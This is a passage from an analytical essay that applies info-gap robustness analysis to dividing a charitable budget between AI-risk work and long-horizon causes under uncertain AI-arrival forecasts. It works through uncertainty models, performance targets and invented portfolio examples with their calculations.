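Here *h* is again a share of probability. Up to that share may move to later dates or to "never", but none may move to earlier dates. At *h* = 0.2, the chance of arrival by 2040 could be anything from 40% to 60%. The analyst could also require that probability move only to later dates in the Wasserstein model, where *h* would limit how many years later the average date can be.

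Ben-Haim (2009) uses one-sided information in a similar way in *Info-Gap Forecasting and the Advantage of Sub-Optimal Models*. He considers the European Central Bank's interest rates after the September 11 attacks, when economic reasoning suggested which way rates would move but not how far. His general formula has separate weights for errors above and below the estimate, and either weight can be zero. Ferson and Tucker (2008), in *Probability boxes as info-gap models*, discuss the closely related probability box, which sets upper and lower bounds on a cumulative distribution such as *F(t)*. In the delay-only model, the upper bound is the nominal forecast, and the lower bound falls as *h* grows.

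Because this model allows only delays, it can determine which grant is more robust before any calculation. The institution-building grant is worth more if AI arrives later, so a delay can never lower its value. If it meets its target under the nominal forecast, its robustness horizon is unlimited. An acceleration-only model would give the same advantage to the AI-risk grant. Past revisions have gone both ways, so they don't justify either restriction for a forecast like Ord's, which has no condition about slowdowns.

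### Comparing horizons across models

A horizon of 0.2 means something different in each model. The next table shows which chances of arrival by 2040 each model allows at that horizon when the forecast gives 60%. The last column shows whether any of these chances is below about 47%, the level below which the institution-building grant ranks ahead. The Wasserstein figures assume that the forecast divides each period's probability equally among its years.

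| Uncertainty model | Meaning of *h* = 0.2 | Chance of arrival by 2040 | Can the order of the grants reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional error at each date | Each probability is off by up to a fifth of itself | 52–68% | No |
| Total variation | A fifth of the probability is on the wrong dates | 40–80% | Yes |
| Contamination | A fifth of the weight goes to an unknown distribution | 48–68% | No |
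| Wasserstein | Dates are off by about ten weeks on average | 49–66% | No |
| Delay only | A fifth of the probability belongs later | 40–60% | Yes |

The Wasserstein range is wide for an average error of ten weeks because much of the probability lies just before the end of 2040 and only has to move a year or two to fall after that date.

Ben-Haim shows that if one model's sets always lie inside another's, a decision is at least as robust under the smaller sets. Contamination sets lie inside total-variation sets, so an allocation's horizon is never shorter under contamination than under total variation. A longer horizon under contamination may only reflect the smaller sets, so the two numbers aren't interchangeable. Contamination and delay-only sets overlap, but neither contains the other. Contamination can move probability earlier, while a delay-only model can take all 20 points from one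 period. Ben-Haim calls such models "not commensurate" because they contain different information.

Changing the unit also changes the number, so a Wasserstein horizon of 6 years becomes 0.6 decades for the same set of distributions. Even in the same unit, two models of uncertainty can give different robustness values for the same object. In *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness* (2020), Ben-Haim calculates how large an unexpected load a beam can bear, with *h* in units of load. If the estimated load is zero, his formulas give a robustness about 23% higher when the error tapers off towards the ends of the beam than when it can be equally large everywhere.

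The choice of model can affect which option is more robust, as well as by how much. In the example of the service with overnight clients, the best estimate is an average of three clients a night, and the manager wants the service's capacity to match the number who turn up. On this estimate, capacities of two and three each have a 78% chance of a mismatch. In one model, the average may be wrong by up to a fraction *h*. A capacity of three is then more robust if the manager's limit on the chance of a mismatch is under 90%, and a capacity of two is more robust if the limit is higher. In the other model, the probability of each number of clients may be wrong by up to a fraction *h*, and the two capacities are equally robust at every limit.

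Ben-Haim advises choosing the strictest family of sets consistent with what the analyst already knows. For an arrival forecast, each restriction therefore needs a reason. The analyst has reason to consider only delays if the forecast leaves out slowdowns, and to measure errors in years if they trust the forecaster's picture of events but not the schedule. Without such reasons, total variation is safer than the other models because it lets misplaced probability move from any date to any other, though an allocation will usually look less robust under it. The horizons of the two allocations are comparable only if both are calculated with the same model, unit and cap.

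## What an allocation must achieve: value by arrival date and the target

Before anyone can say how large a forecast error a portfolio survives, they need a way to score the portfolio under any arrival distribution, and a score that counts as failure. The score extends the expected value of a single grant to a whole budget:

EV(*w*, *p*) = Σ *w(c)* × [Σ *p(t)* × *v(c, t)*]

Here *v(c, t)* is the good that the whole budget would do in cause *c* if transformative AI arrived in year *t*. The sum in brackets is that cause's expected value, calculated as for a single grant. The outer sum weights each cause's expected value by *w(c)*, the cause's share of the budget.

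Plotting *v(c, t)* against the arrival date gives the cause's value curve. A portfolio's curve is the weighted average of its causes' curves, so a rising curve and a falling one can cancel out. With 65% of a budget in the invented AI-risk grant and 35% in the institution-building grant, the portfolio is worth about 6.8 whether AI arrives before or after the end of 2040, so errors in the forecast hardly affect it. But its expected value is lower than the 7.6 that the AI-risk grant alone has on the nominal forecast.

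The formula assumes that a tenth of the budget does a tenth as much good as the whole. This is reasonable for a small donor in a large field, but not for a funder who pays for much of the field. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) guess that doubling a year's spending on AI safety research would produce only 1.23 times as much new research. The formula also assumes that the budget has no effect on when AI arrives. That is wrong for a campaign to pause AI, which aims to change *p(t)*.

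### AI-risk work

The usual argument is that AI-risk work is worth most if AI arrives soon. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, makes this argument for any risk whose timing is uncertain. Extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on the risk later. If AI arrives early, less work will have been done by then, so one more person's contribution matters more. If each doubling of the total work is equally valuable, an extra researcher-year is worth ten times as much when AI arrives after 1,000 researcher-years of work as when it arrives after 10,000.

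Trevor Levin, on the blog Multiplier, tries to quantify this for someone considering a master's degree in public policy. The degree would take up 2027 and 2028, then make them 40% more effective until the end of 2036. Levin asks when the most important decisions about AI will happen, since some will come before transformative AI and some after. He uses rough figures from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who puts 15% of their importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. On these figures, taking the degree scores slightly higher, at 63 (1.4 × 45), than skipping it, at 60. But Levin also thinks work matters about three times as much if the crucial period comes before 2029. Tripling the first 15% raises the score for skipping the degree to 90, while the score for taking it stays at 63.

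Levin warns that his multipliers may be completely wrong, because he adapted them from a survey that asked a slightly different question. He also combines them with the probabilities into a single distribution, which we can't do in an info-gap analysis. The horizon *h* measures error in *p(t)* alone, so any multiplier for early work belongs in *v(c, t)*.

The curve may also rise before it falls. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The benefit of preventing an AI takeover is the reduction in its probability multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover. The note estimates that this future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because an early arrival makes extreme concentration of power more likely.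 It is also worth 55–90% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 one, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by 2045. If the future is worth 50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, cutting takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as cutting it by 1.5 points in the 2027 one.

Researchers who can start immediately might achieve that larger reduction. Money is harder to use quickly, because new organisations need time to start and new staff need training. Forethought therefore expects work against takeover to do most good if AI arrives in 2 to 10 years, with direct work most useful towards the early end of that range and funding most useful towards the late end. A cause allocation divides money, so an AI-heavy portfolio could miss its target if AI arrives either too early or too late.

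Cook and Corlouer's model shows another way this could happen. They score a spending plan by its probability of success at each arrival date, weighted by the arrival distribution and discounted for other catastrophes. This is the bracketed part of the formula, applied to one cause. The probability of success follows an S-shaped curve as the field does more research and gains influence over AI developers. Extra work achieves almost nothing at the flat bottom of the curve, so if AI arrives while the field is still there, the grant that looked most urgent may have made very little difference.

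In the same model, research loses about 3% of its relevance a year, and influence loses about 25% because the companies that the field can influence lose their lead to others. After three years, research would keep 91% of its relevance and influence 47%. After thirteen years, they would keep 68% and 4%. So the value of a grant to influence today's AI companies falls much faster with later AI arrival than the value of a research grant, although both count as AI-risk work. These figures are guesses too, since the model has around 40 inputs and Cook spent as little as five minutes on some of them.

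### Work that takes years to pay off

Ord's book keeps 80% of its expected value if there is a 1 in 5 chance that AI comes first. He told Wiblin that a loss of 20% or even 50% is easily outweighed when a project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternatives. Suppose a slow project is worthless if AI comes first, which has probability *q*, and a quick project is worth 1 either way. The slow project has the higher expected value if completing it in time would be worth more than 1/(1 − *q*). That threshold is 1.25 when *q* is 20%, 2 when it is 50%, and 10 when it is 90%.

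The thresholds are higher if quick work is worth more when AI comes early. With the threefold multiplier from Multiplier, the slow project needs a value of 1.75 when *q* is 20% and 4 when *q* is 50%. Ord accepts that the present neglect of AI safety can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. With this multiplier, a slow project worth 10 remains the better choice until *q* reaches 75%. One worth 2 loses once *q* passes 25%, so the ranking reverses if a forecast of 20% is more than 5 points too low.

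The evidence for such large multiples is thin. In his essay for Forethought, Ord cites Giving What We Can, his book *The Precipice*, and the field of AI governance, which Allan Dafoe was trying to found ten years ago and now has hundreds of practitioners. These are successes he knows well, and they don't show how many similar projects failed. His own estimate is fairly modest. He guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it will remain their best option about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

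The result of compounding growth depends heavily on the growth rate. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good, at 10–25% a year. Over 20 years, 10% growth multiplies a movement by about 7, and 25% growth multiplies it by about 87. An analyst drawing the value curve for a young organisation can therefore be fairly sure that it is low for arrival next year, but much less sure how high it rises for arrival in 2046.

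Greenblatt replied in the comments on Ord's Forethought essay that most people should still focus on short timelines. He expects work aimed at an early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, and thinks that in practice work aimed at a late arrival transfers less well to an early one. There is some reason to agree, since researchers who gather to work on an urgent problem can move to other problems if they have more time, while a half-built institution may be useless if AI arrives early.

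But urgent work can have drawbacks if AI comes late. Ord warns against compromising one's values to please whoever currently runs the leading companies and governments, and against making predictions that would discredit the field if nothing dramatic happened for years. Unfinished long-term research may also be more useful than Greenblatt suggests. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a very incomplete research agenda could help direct the AI systems that later take over the research.

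The values chosen for the two invented grants already build in something like Greenblatt's view. The AI-risk grant keeps 4 of its 10 units if AI comes late, while the institution-building grant keeps only 1 of its 12 if AI comes early. If institution-building kept 4 instead, the grants would tie at a 57% chance of arrival by 2040, instead of 47%. An error of 3 points in a 60% forecast would then be enough to reverse the ranking. A robustness horizon for timeline errors doesn't capture this weakness, because it is calculated with the value curves held fixed.

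### Immediate health benefits

Mosquito nets last about three years, as a reader pointed out in a discussion of Rethink Priorities' work on AI timelines. If AI ended malaria one year after a charity distributed a net, the net would already have prevented about a third of the infections it could prevent over its lifetime. An arrival date more than about three years away doesn't change how many infections the net prevents, so the value curve is flat after that point.

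The value is the same for every arrival date only if the analyst counts infections or deaths. If the analyst counts years of healthy life instead, the value of saving a child also depends on what happens to the child after AI arrives, which could range from an early death to a very long and prosperous life.

The best allocation can depend more on which outcomes the analyst values than on the timeline forecast. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents a simple model of how fast to spend on AI safety research. An early draft gave no value to money left over after AGI arrives, and it recommended spending a much larger share of the budget each decade, sometimes all of it. When the model did value leftover money, it never recommended spending more than 5% a year, even with a median arrival only ten years away.

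Comparing nets with AI-risk work requires a common unit. Rethink Priorities has been developing software for this, called the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model. One reader commented that its results for existential-risk work depend mostly on the assumed size of the future, meaning how long it lasts and how fast civilisation expands. If an analyst counts everyone who might ever live, AI-risk work could be worth thousands of times as much as nets at every arrival date, and no timeline error would change their order. But if the analyst counts only people alive today, the order may depend on the arrival date. Whom to count is a moral choice that the analyst has to make before drawing the curves.

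### Three kinds of target

The simplest performance target is an absolute floor, which requires the allocation's expected value to be at least some fixed number under every distribution that the uncertainty model allows. A relative target requires the allocation to achieve some share, such as 80%, of the value that the best available allocation would produce under the same distribution. A third kind of target requires the allocation to do at least as well as one rival, and so measures the robustness of the ranking itself.

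The AI-risk grant has a different tolerance under each of them. The table shows how far the chance of arrival by 2040 can fall from 60% before the grant misses the target. The institution-building grant is the only alternative.

| Target for the AI-risk grant | Lowest chance of arrival by 2040 at which it passes | Error tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of at least 6 | 33% | 27 points |
| At least 80% of the best achievable | 38% | 22 points |
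| At least as good as institution-building | 47% | 13 points |

With an error of 25 points, the grant would still be worth more than 6, but institution-building would be worth over 8. A funder who saw only the first row might think the choice of grant was safe against such an error, because an absolute floor doesn't show whether the money would have done more good elsewhere.

Measuring an allocation's value as a share of the best achievable does detect this, as Cook and Corlouer's results show. They compared the best spending schedule they could find with one that spends 4% of a fund each year. At their middle level of difficulty, the best schedule did 39% better for a median arrival date of 2030, 15% better for 2040 and 12% better for 2050. The 4% schedule achieved about 72%, 87% and 89% of the best schedule's value, so it would meet an 80% target for 2040 and 2050 but not for 2030.

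Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the model to study forecast errors. A funder who was nearly certain of the wrong timeline, with a median of 2027 instead of 2039 or the reverse, would achieve 71–83% of what the best schedule would, so switching could gain 20–40%. Changes of less than 10 percentage points in the funder's confidence made little or no difference.

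This target's weakness is that it depends on which options the analyst includes. If a health grant worth 9 at every date becomes available, the AI-risk grant falls below 80% of the best option at a 53% chance of arrival by 2040. Its tolerance drops from 22 points to 7, although the AI-risk grant itself has not changed. The analyst also has to compare each allocation with the best one for each distribution, not for each actual date. Otherwise the target penalises a sensible plan for failing to predict the year, which is close to the mistake Ord described to Wiblin of choosing a plan to avoid regret.

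For a comparison with a rival, the condition is

EV(*w*, *p*) − EV(*w′*, *p*) ≥ 0 for every *p* in *U*(*h*),

where *w′* is the rival allocation. Any spending that the two have in common cancels out. If both portfolios put 10% into nets, the analyst doesn't need to know what nets are worth.

A comparison of two allocations must use the same distribution of arrival dates for both. Comparing their separate worst cases can give the wrong answer, because those worst cases may occur under different distributions. With up to 20% of the probability on the wrong dates, the AI-risk grant's lowest expected value is 6.4 and the institution-building grant's is 3.2, so the AI-risk grant seems safely ahead. But those figures come from opposite errors in the forecast. At the 40% chance of arrival that gives the AI-risk grant its 6.4, the institution-building grant has an expected value of 7.6 and ranks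 higher.

### Who sets the target

Whoever is responsible for the money should set the target, because it represents what they are willing to accept. A foundation's board might set a floor equal to what the same budget would achieve in the programme it already funds. Like a target based on the twenty specialists that a safety team needs, this floor has a reason behind it, which a round number chosen by the analyst would lack.

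With a target of 7, the AI-risk grant tolerates a forecast error of 10 points, and with a target of 5 it tolerates 43. At 4 or below, it meets the target under every possible distribution. An analyst can therefore make the grant look robust by lowering the target, without changing the forecast or the value curves. Choosing the target before calculating any horizons prevents this, and showing results for a range of targets lets readers see how much depends on the choice.

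People who share responsibility may want very different floors. Rethink Priorities' leaders faced a similar problem when dividing the organization's resources, and considered formal procedures such as citizen juries and Delphi panels, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds after seeing the group's answers. They hadn't settled on one, but argued that any clear procedure that makes people state their trade-offs is better than one person's intuition.

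Comparing an allocation with a rival avoids the need for a numerical target, but someone still has to choose the rival. If the funder could also support the health grant worth 9 at every date, the AI-risk grant's 13-point margin over institution-building would be irrelevant, because the health grant is better than both on the nominal forecast.

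## Calculating robustness: an AI-heavy and a diversified portfolio compared

The robustness horizon of an allocation is the largest forecast error at which its expected value is still sure to reach the target. As before, *w* is the allocation and *U(h)* is the set of arrival distributions that the analyst allows at horizon *h*. With *r* for the performance target, the definition is

robustness horizon(*w*, *r*) = max { *h* : min EV(*w*, *p*) ≥ *r* },

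where the minimum covers every distribution *p* in *U(h)*.

To apply the formula, the analyst picks a value of *h* and finds the distribution in the set it defines under which the allocation does worst. If the allocation meets the target even then, the analyst tries a larger *h*. The robustness horizon is the largest *h* at which the allocation still meets the target. By convention, Ben-Haim gives a horizon of zero to an option that misses its target even when the estimate is exactly right.

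Troffaes and Gosling (2011), in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, extend the definition to nested sets of probability distributions, the version needed for arrival forecasts. They point out that the analyst can get the robustness curve by plotting the worst expected result against *h* and swapping the axes, without solving for *h* separately at each target.

### Two portfolios and a forecast

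An invented example with three arrival periods shows each step. Forecast A, the nominal forecast, gives transformative AI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2032, a 35% chance from 2033 to 2045, and a 25% chance of arriving later or never. If the middle period's probability is spread evenly across its years, the median falls in 2036, about two years before Ord's.

The budget can go to AI-risk work or to long-horizon causes such as institution-building. As with the two grants, AI-risk work is worth most if AI arrives early, and the long-horizon causes are worth most if it arrives late or never.

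| | Early (by 2032) | Middle (2033–2045) | Late (after 2045 or never) | Expected value under forecast A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in forecast A | 40% | 35% | 25% | |
| Whole budget in AI-risk work | 10 | 6 | 2 | 6.60 |
| Whole budget in long-horizon causes | 0 | 4 | 10 | 3.90 |
| AI-heavy portfolio (90% AI-risk, 10% long-horizon) | 9.0 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 6.33 |
| Diversified portfolio (40% AI-risk, 60% long-horizon) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 4.98 |

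The AI-heavy portfolio's value for early arrival is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0, and its expected value is 0.40 × 9.0 + 0.35 × 5.8 + 0.25 × 2.8 = 6.33. That is 1.35 more than the diversified portfolio's, so a funder who trusted forecast A would choose the AI-heavy one.

Suppose the funder already supports a programme that would achieve 4.5 with the same budget, and so sets the target at 4.5. Under forecast A, both portfolios exceed the target, the AI-heavy portfolio by 1.83 and the diversified portfolio by 0.48.

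### Finding the worst error

The calculation first uses the total variation model, in which *h* is the share of the probability that may be on the wrong dates. An error of a given size does the most damage when it moves probability from the portfolio's best period to its worst.

For the AI-heavy portfolio, that means moving probability from early to late arrival. Each unit of probability moved lowers the expected value by 9.0 − 2.8 = 6.2, so

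lowest EV = 6.33 − 6.2*h*.

Setting this equal to the target of 4.5 gives *h* = 1.83 / 6.2 = 0.295. The portfolio meets its target as long as forecast A has no more than 29.5 percentage points of probability in the wrong place. At that limit, the chance of early arrival falls from 40% to 10.5%, and the chance of late arrival rises from 25% to 54.5%.

The diversified portfolio does worst if AI comes early, so its worst error goes the other way. Each unit of probability moved from late to early arrival costs 6.8 − 4.0 = 2.8, which gives

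lowest EV = 4.98 − 2.8*h*

and a horizon of 0.48 / 2.8 = 0.171. Per point of error, the diversified portfolio loses less than half as much as the AI-heavy one. It is still less robust at this target because it has only about a quarter of the margin.

*Extremum Problems with Total Variation Distance and their Applications* (2013) contains the general rule behind these formulas. Misplacing a share of the probability can raise or lower an expected value by at most that share times the gap between the best and worst outcomes.

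The actual fall can be smaller than the limit, because the best period may have too little probability to move. Forecast A gives late arrival only 25%. Moving all of that to early arrival lowers the diversified portfolio's value to 4.98 − 0.70 = 4.28. Any further fall has to come from moving probability from the middle period to the early one, which lowers the value by only 4.8 − 4.0 = 0.8 per unit of probability.

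This matters if the funder would accept a target of 4.1. The first 0.25 of error brings the diversified portfolio down to 4.28. Dropping the remaining 0.18 to the target takes another 0.18 / 0.8 = 0.225 of error, so its horizon is 0.25 + 0.225 = 0.475. The AI-heavy portfolio still has probability left in the early period, so its horizon is 2.23 / 6.2 = 0.360. At this lower target, the diversified portfolio is more robust.

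| Target | AI-heavy horizon | Diversified horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 6.33 | 0 | Misses under forecast A |
| 5.5 | 0.134 | Misses under forecast A |
| 4.98 | 0.218 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 0.295 | 0.171 |
| 4.3 | 0.327 | 0.243 |
| 4.2 | 0.344 | 0.350 |
| 4.1 | 0.360 | 0.475 |
| 4.0 | 0.376 | Unlimited |

At a target of 4.0, the diversified portfolio's horizon is unlimited because the portfolio is worth at least 4.0 in every period, so no arrival distribution can bring its value below the target.

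### Trading the target for robustness

Lowering the target lengthens the horizon. The definition alone implies that a lower target can never shorten it, because an allocation worth at least 4.5 under every distribution in a set is also worth at least 4.1 under all of them. Ben-Haim (2000), in *Robust Rationality and Decisions Under Severe Uncertainty*, proves that under some further conditions on the sets and the measure of success, robustness always falls as the required reward rises, as long as robustness is above zero. He calls this a gambler's theorem because the decision-maker has to choose how much security to give up for a higher reward, even though the theorem uses no probabilities.

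Options differ in how much performance a decision-maker must give up to gain a given amount of robustness. Ben-Haim and Cogan call this the cost of robustness and describe it as the slope of the robustness curve. In their example, a force must push a spring of uncertain stiffness at least a required distance. With their numbers, lowering the required distance from 3 to 2 adds 0.5 to the robustness, and lowering it from 2 to 1 adds another 1.5.

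The AI-heavy portfolio's target must fall by 0.62 for the portfolio to tolerate another 10 points of forecast error. The diversified portfolio's target must fall by 0.28 for the same gain while it is above 4.28, but by only 0.08 once it is below 4.28. Lowering the diversified portfolio's target from 4.3 to 4.1 almost doubles the forecast error it can tolerate.

Ben-Haim encourages decision-makers to use this information. He writes that they don't have to fix the required reward in advance, and may accept slightly less when they see how much robustness they would gain. But a funder who lowers the target from 4.5 to 4.1 after seeing the table should be able to explain why 4.1 is acceptable when the existing programme would achieve 4.5.

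### No robustness at the predicted value

Each portfolio's horizon is zero when the target equals its expected value under forecast A. The AI-heavy portfolio has no robustness at a target of 6.33, because moving one percentage point from early to late arrival lowers its expected value to 6.27. The diversified portfolio likewise has none at 4.98. Ben-Haim and Cogan call this property zeroing and conclude that a best model's predictions are a poor basis for planning decisions when the model may be badly wrong.

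Their conclusion goes further than the arithmetic supports. Zero robustness at 6.33 means only that the funder can't treat 6.33 as a guaranteed minimum, not that the estimate is biased. An error in forecast A could also raise the AI-heavy portfolio's expected value. One portfolio's higher predicted value is still relevant, because it leaves more room above any given target.

Zeroing has exceptions, although Ben-Haim and Cogan write that it holds for all info-gap robustness functions. The health grant worth 9 at every arrival date has a predicted value of 9 and meets a target of 9 under every arrival distribution. Zeroing requires that arbitrarily small errors can lower the option's expected value. This is true of both portfolios under total variation, but not of every option or uncertainty model.

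### Where the curves cross

The two robustness curves cross at a target of about 4.21, where both portfolios tolerate an error of about 0.343. At any higher target that either of them can meet, the AI-heavy portfolio is more robust. Between 2.8 and 4.21, the diversified portfolio is more robust. Neither portfolio can miss a target of 2.8 or lower.

In this example, diversifying makes the budget more robust only for a funder with modest requirements. It reduces the value lost with each point of error, but it also lowers the starting value from 6.33 to 4.98, and the smaller loss makes up for this only when the error is large.

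Ben-Haim calls this kind of choice an innovation dilemma. One option, often a new technology, has a better predicted result than the other but is more vulnerable to errors in the estimates. The robustness curves of the two options cross, so the preferred one depends on how good a result the decision-maker needs. In Ben-Haim's example of two investment portfolios, if the investor needs a return close to the riskier portfolio's predicted return, the safer one would fall short even if the estimates were right.

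The same thing can happen when fitting a line to data. In an example from Ben-Haim, a slope of 2.50 fits five data points best, with a mean squared error of 4.82, while a slope of 2.60 has an error of 4.94. But the true relationship may be curved by an unknown amount. If the analyst can accept an error of 5.14, the slope of 2.60 tolerates about twice as much curvature as the slope of 2.50.

Troffaes and Gosling found that the best choice can change many times as the requirement changes. They considered a herd of 250 imported animals in which the probability that an animal is infected is unknown. If the expected cost must stay below 0.5 million units, testing 2 animals is the most robust choice. As the acceptable cost rises to 4 million, the most robust number of tests rises to 13.

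A funder who has a view on how large the error might be can also use the curves by fixing *h* and comparing the portfolios' lowest expected values. With an error of up to 0.20, the AI-heavy portfolio is worth at least 5.09 and the diversified one at least 4.42. With an error of up to 0.40, the figures are 3.85 and 4.16. Choosing the option with the highest worst-case expected value is called the Γ-maximin rule, or Γ-minimax when minimising losses. Troffaes and Gosling prove that, under fairly mild conditions, this rule selects the same option as an info-gap analysis with the corresponding target. A funder therefore needs either a target or an estimate of how wrong forecast A might be, but not both.

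### When the ranking reverses

The next calculation tests the ranking itself, using the same arrival distribution for both portfolios. The AI-heavy portfolio is better by 5.0 if AI arrives early and by 1.0 in the middle period, and worse by 4.0 if AI arrives late. The worst error for its lead therefore moves probability from early to late arrival, at a cost of 5.0 + 4.0 = 9.0 per unit. The lead under forecast A is 1.35, so it disappears at

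*h* = 1.35 / 9.0 = 0.15.

At that point the chances of early, middle and late arrival are 25%, 35% and 40%, and both portfolios have an expected value of 5.40. The AI-heavy portfolio has lost 0.93, and the diversified one has gained 0.42.

The AI-heavy portfolio tolerates an error almost twice as large before it misses its target of 4.5. But a funder who chose it could meet the target and still have the worse portfolio. For example, if 20 percentage points of probability should move from early to late AI arrival, the AI-heavy portfolio is worth 5.09 and the diversified portfolio is worth 5.54.

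Ben-Haim calls the robustness of a ranking "decision stability" and tests it on the equipment of an army division. By one standard index, a division with newer tanks, helicopters and anti-tank missiles is about 14% more effective than one with a standard mix, measured against the average of the two. Ben-Haim then allows a separate error in each division's score, up to some percentage of that average. The ranking holds for errors of only up to 6.9%, half the apparent advantage, because one division may be worse than its score while the other is better.

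The two charitable portfolios depend on the same forecast, so their errors can't be independent in this way. Their ranking is fragile instead because a delay that hurts the AI-heavy portfolio also helps the diversified one, and both effects narrow the gap between them.

### The same portfolios under other kinds of error

In the calculations so far, misplaced probability could go anywhere. The next table repeats the calculation for three other uncertainty models, with the target still at 4.5. The last column shows the largest error at which the AI-heavy portfolio keeps its lead.

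| Uncertainty model | AI-heavy horizon | Diversified horizon | Horizon for the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.295 | 0.171 | 0.150 |
| Delay only | 0.295 | Unlimited | 0.150 |
| Contamination | 0.518 | 0.490 | 0.252 |
| Fractional error in each period | 0.901 | 0.585 | 0.474 |

The AI-heavy portfolio's horizon is the same under the delay-only model, because the portfolio's worst error was already a delay. A delay can never hurt the diversified portfolio, just as it can never hurt the institution-building grant, so the diversified portfolio has unlimited robustness even at its predicted value of 4.98. This is another exception to zeroing.

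Under contamination, which gives a weight of *h* to an unknown distribution, the lowest expected values are

AI-heavy: (1 − *h*) × 6.33 + *h* × 2.8 = 6.33 − 3.53*h*

Diversified: (1 − *h*) × 4.98 + *h* × 4.0 = 4.98 − 0.98*h*.

Both portfolios still meet the target when forecast A has only a little over half the weight. They are now almost equally robust, and the curves cross at a target of about 4.46 instead of 4.21.

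Between those two targets, which portfolio is more robust depends on the uncertainty model. At a target of 4.4, the AI-heavy portfolio has a horizon of 0.311 under total variation, and the diversified one has 0.207. Under contamination the horizons are 0.547 and 0.592, so the diversified portfolio is more robust. Total variation is the right model for someone who thinks forecast A may have shifted probability from late to early arrival, while someone who thinks the whole method behind the forecast may be worthless has more reason to use contamination.

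The fractional model's sets are smaller than those of total variation or contamination, so its longer horizons don't make either portfolio safer.

### A mixture of the two

Spending 60% of this budget on AI-risk work and 40% on long-horizon causes is more robust than either portfolio. This mix is worth 6.0 if arrival is early and 5.2 if it is middle or late. Because its value is never below 5.2, it meets the target of 4.5 under every arrival distribution and every uncertainty model. Its expected value under forecast A is 5.52.

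This security reduces expected value by 0.81, or about 13%, relative to the AI-heavy portfolio. The mix also beats the diversified portfolio by 0.54 under forecast A, and does worse than that portfolio only if AI arrives late.

Any share of AI-risk work from 45% to 68% guarantees a value of at least 4.5, so the share does not have to be exactly 60%. Below 45%, the value falls short of 4.5 if AI arrives early, and above 68%, it falls short if AI arrives late. The 60/40 split has the highest guaranteed value because a larger AI-risk share lowers the portfolio's value if AI arrives late, and a smaller one lowers it if AI arrives in the middle period.

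The mix is less useful to a funder with a higher target. At a target of 5.4, the mix and the AI-heavy portfolio both tolerate an error of 0.15, which is also the error at which the ranking reverses. The two errors match because, when the chances are 25%, 35% and 40%, AI-risk work and long-horizon causes are each worth 5.40 for the whole budget, so every split between them is worth 5.40 too. No split can therefore guarantee more than 5.40 against errors of 0.15.

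For targets above 5.4, moving more money into AI-risk work makes the budget more robust. At a target of 6.0, the 60/40 mix fails even under forecast A, the AI-heavy portfolio has a horizon of 0.053, and a budget entirely in AI-risk work has a horizon of 0.075. Ben-Haim accepts this dependence on the target and says that info-gap theory doesn't determine a unique rational decision. A funder who wants 6.0 has to bet on early or middle arrival, because only AI-risk work can produce that much under forecasts close to A.

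All of these results assume constant returns, where each additional dollar in a cause does as much good as the one before it. If the best AI-risk grants run out, the AI-heavy portfolio loses the most value. Suppose that money beyond the first 60% of the budget does only half as much good in either cause. The diversified portfolio and the 60/40 mix are unaffected, since neither puts more than 60% into one cause. The AI-heavy portfolio's values fall to 7.5, 4.9 and 2.5, and its expected value under forecast A falls to 5.34. The mix now has a higher expected value than the AI-heavy portfolio under that forecast, as well as being more robust. At a target of 4.5, the AI-heavy horizon drops to 0.84 / 5.0 = 0.168, just below the diversified portfolio's 0.171.

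Fixed costs can have the opposite effect. If a new institution needs half the budget to open, the mix's 40% achieves nothing, and the mix's values fall to 6.0, 3.6 and 1.2. Its expected value is then 3.96, which misses the target even if the forecast is correct.

The example also assumes that spending on one cause doesn't change what the other achieves. That would be wrong if, say, the new institutions helped AI-risk researchers influence governments.

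### Opportuneness

Forecast errors can also help. Info-gap theory measures this with opportuneness, the smallest error at which an especially good result becomes possible. With *r*ʷ for that result, which Ben-Haim calls a windfall, the definition reverses the maximum and minimum in the formula for robustness:

opportuneness(*w*, *r*ʷ) = min { *h* : max EV(*w*, *p*) ≥ *r*ʷ }.

A large robustness horizon is good, but a small opportuneness value is better than a large one because a small favourable error would then be enough to produce a windfall. Ben-Haim and Cogan distinguish the windfall, which the decision-maker would merely be glad to have, from the performance requirement, where falling short counts as failure.

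Suppose the funder counts an expected value of 7.0 as a windfall. The AI-heavy portfolio gains most when probability moves from late to early arrival, at 6.2 per unit of probability. Its expected value must rise by 0.67 to reach 7.0, so its opportuneness is 0.67 / 6.2 = 0.108 under total variation. The portfolio reaches 7.0 if forecast A puts early arrival about 11 percentage points too low and late arrival 11 points too high. A windfall of 7.5 would require an error of 0.189. Ben-Haim proves, as a companion to the gambler's theorem, that a larger windfall always requires a larger error under the same kind of conditions.

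The diversified portfolio can't reach 7.0, because it is worth only 6.8 even if late arrival is certain. The 60/40 mix can't reach 7.0 either, since it is worth at most 6.0. Ben-Haim sets the opportuneness value to infinity in such cases.

A windfall here means that the grants do more good, not that the world turns out better. A funder could reasonably hope that AI arrives late and still find that early arrival made the grants more valuable.

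Robustness and opportuneness sometimes favour the same choice. With a target of 4.5 and a windfall of 7.0, the AI-heavy portfolio is better than the diversified one on both measures. Moving from the AI-heavy portfolio to the 60/40 mix, however, makes robustness unlimited but rules out the windfall. Ben-Haim expects most decision-makers to put robustness first and use opportuneness to choose between otherwise similar options.

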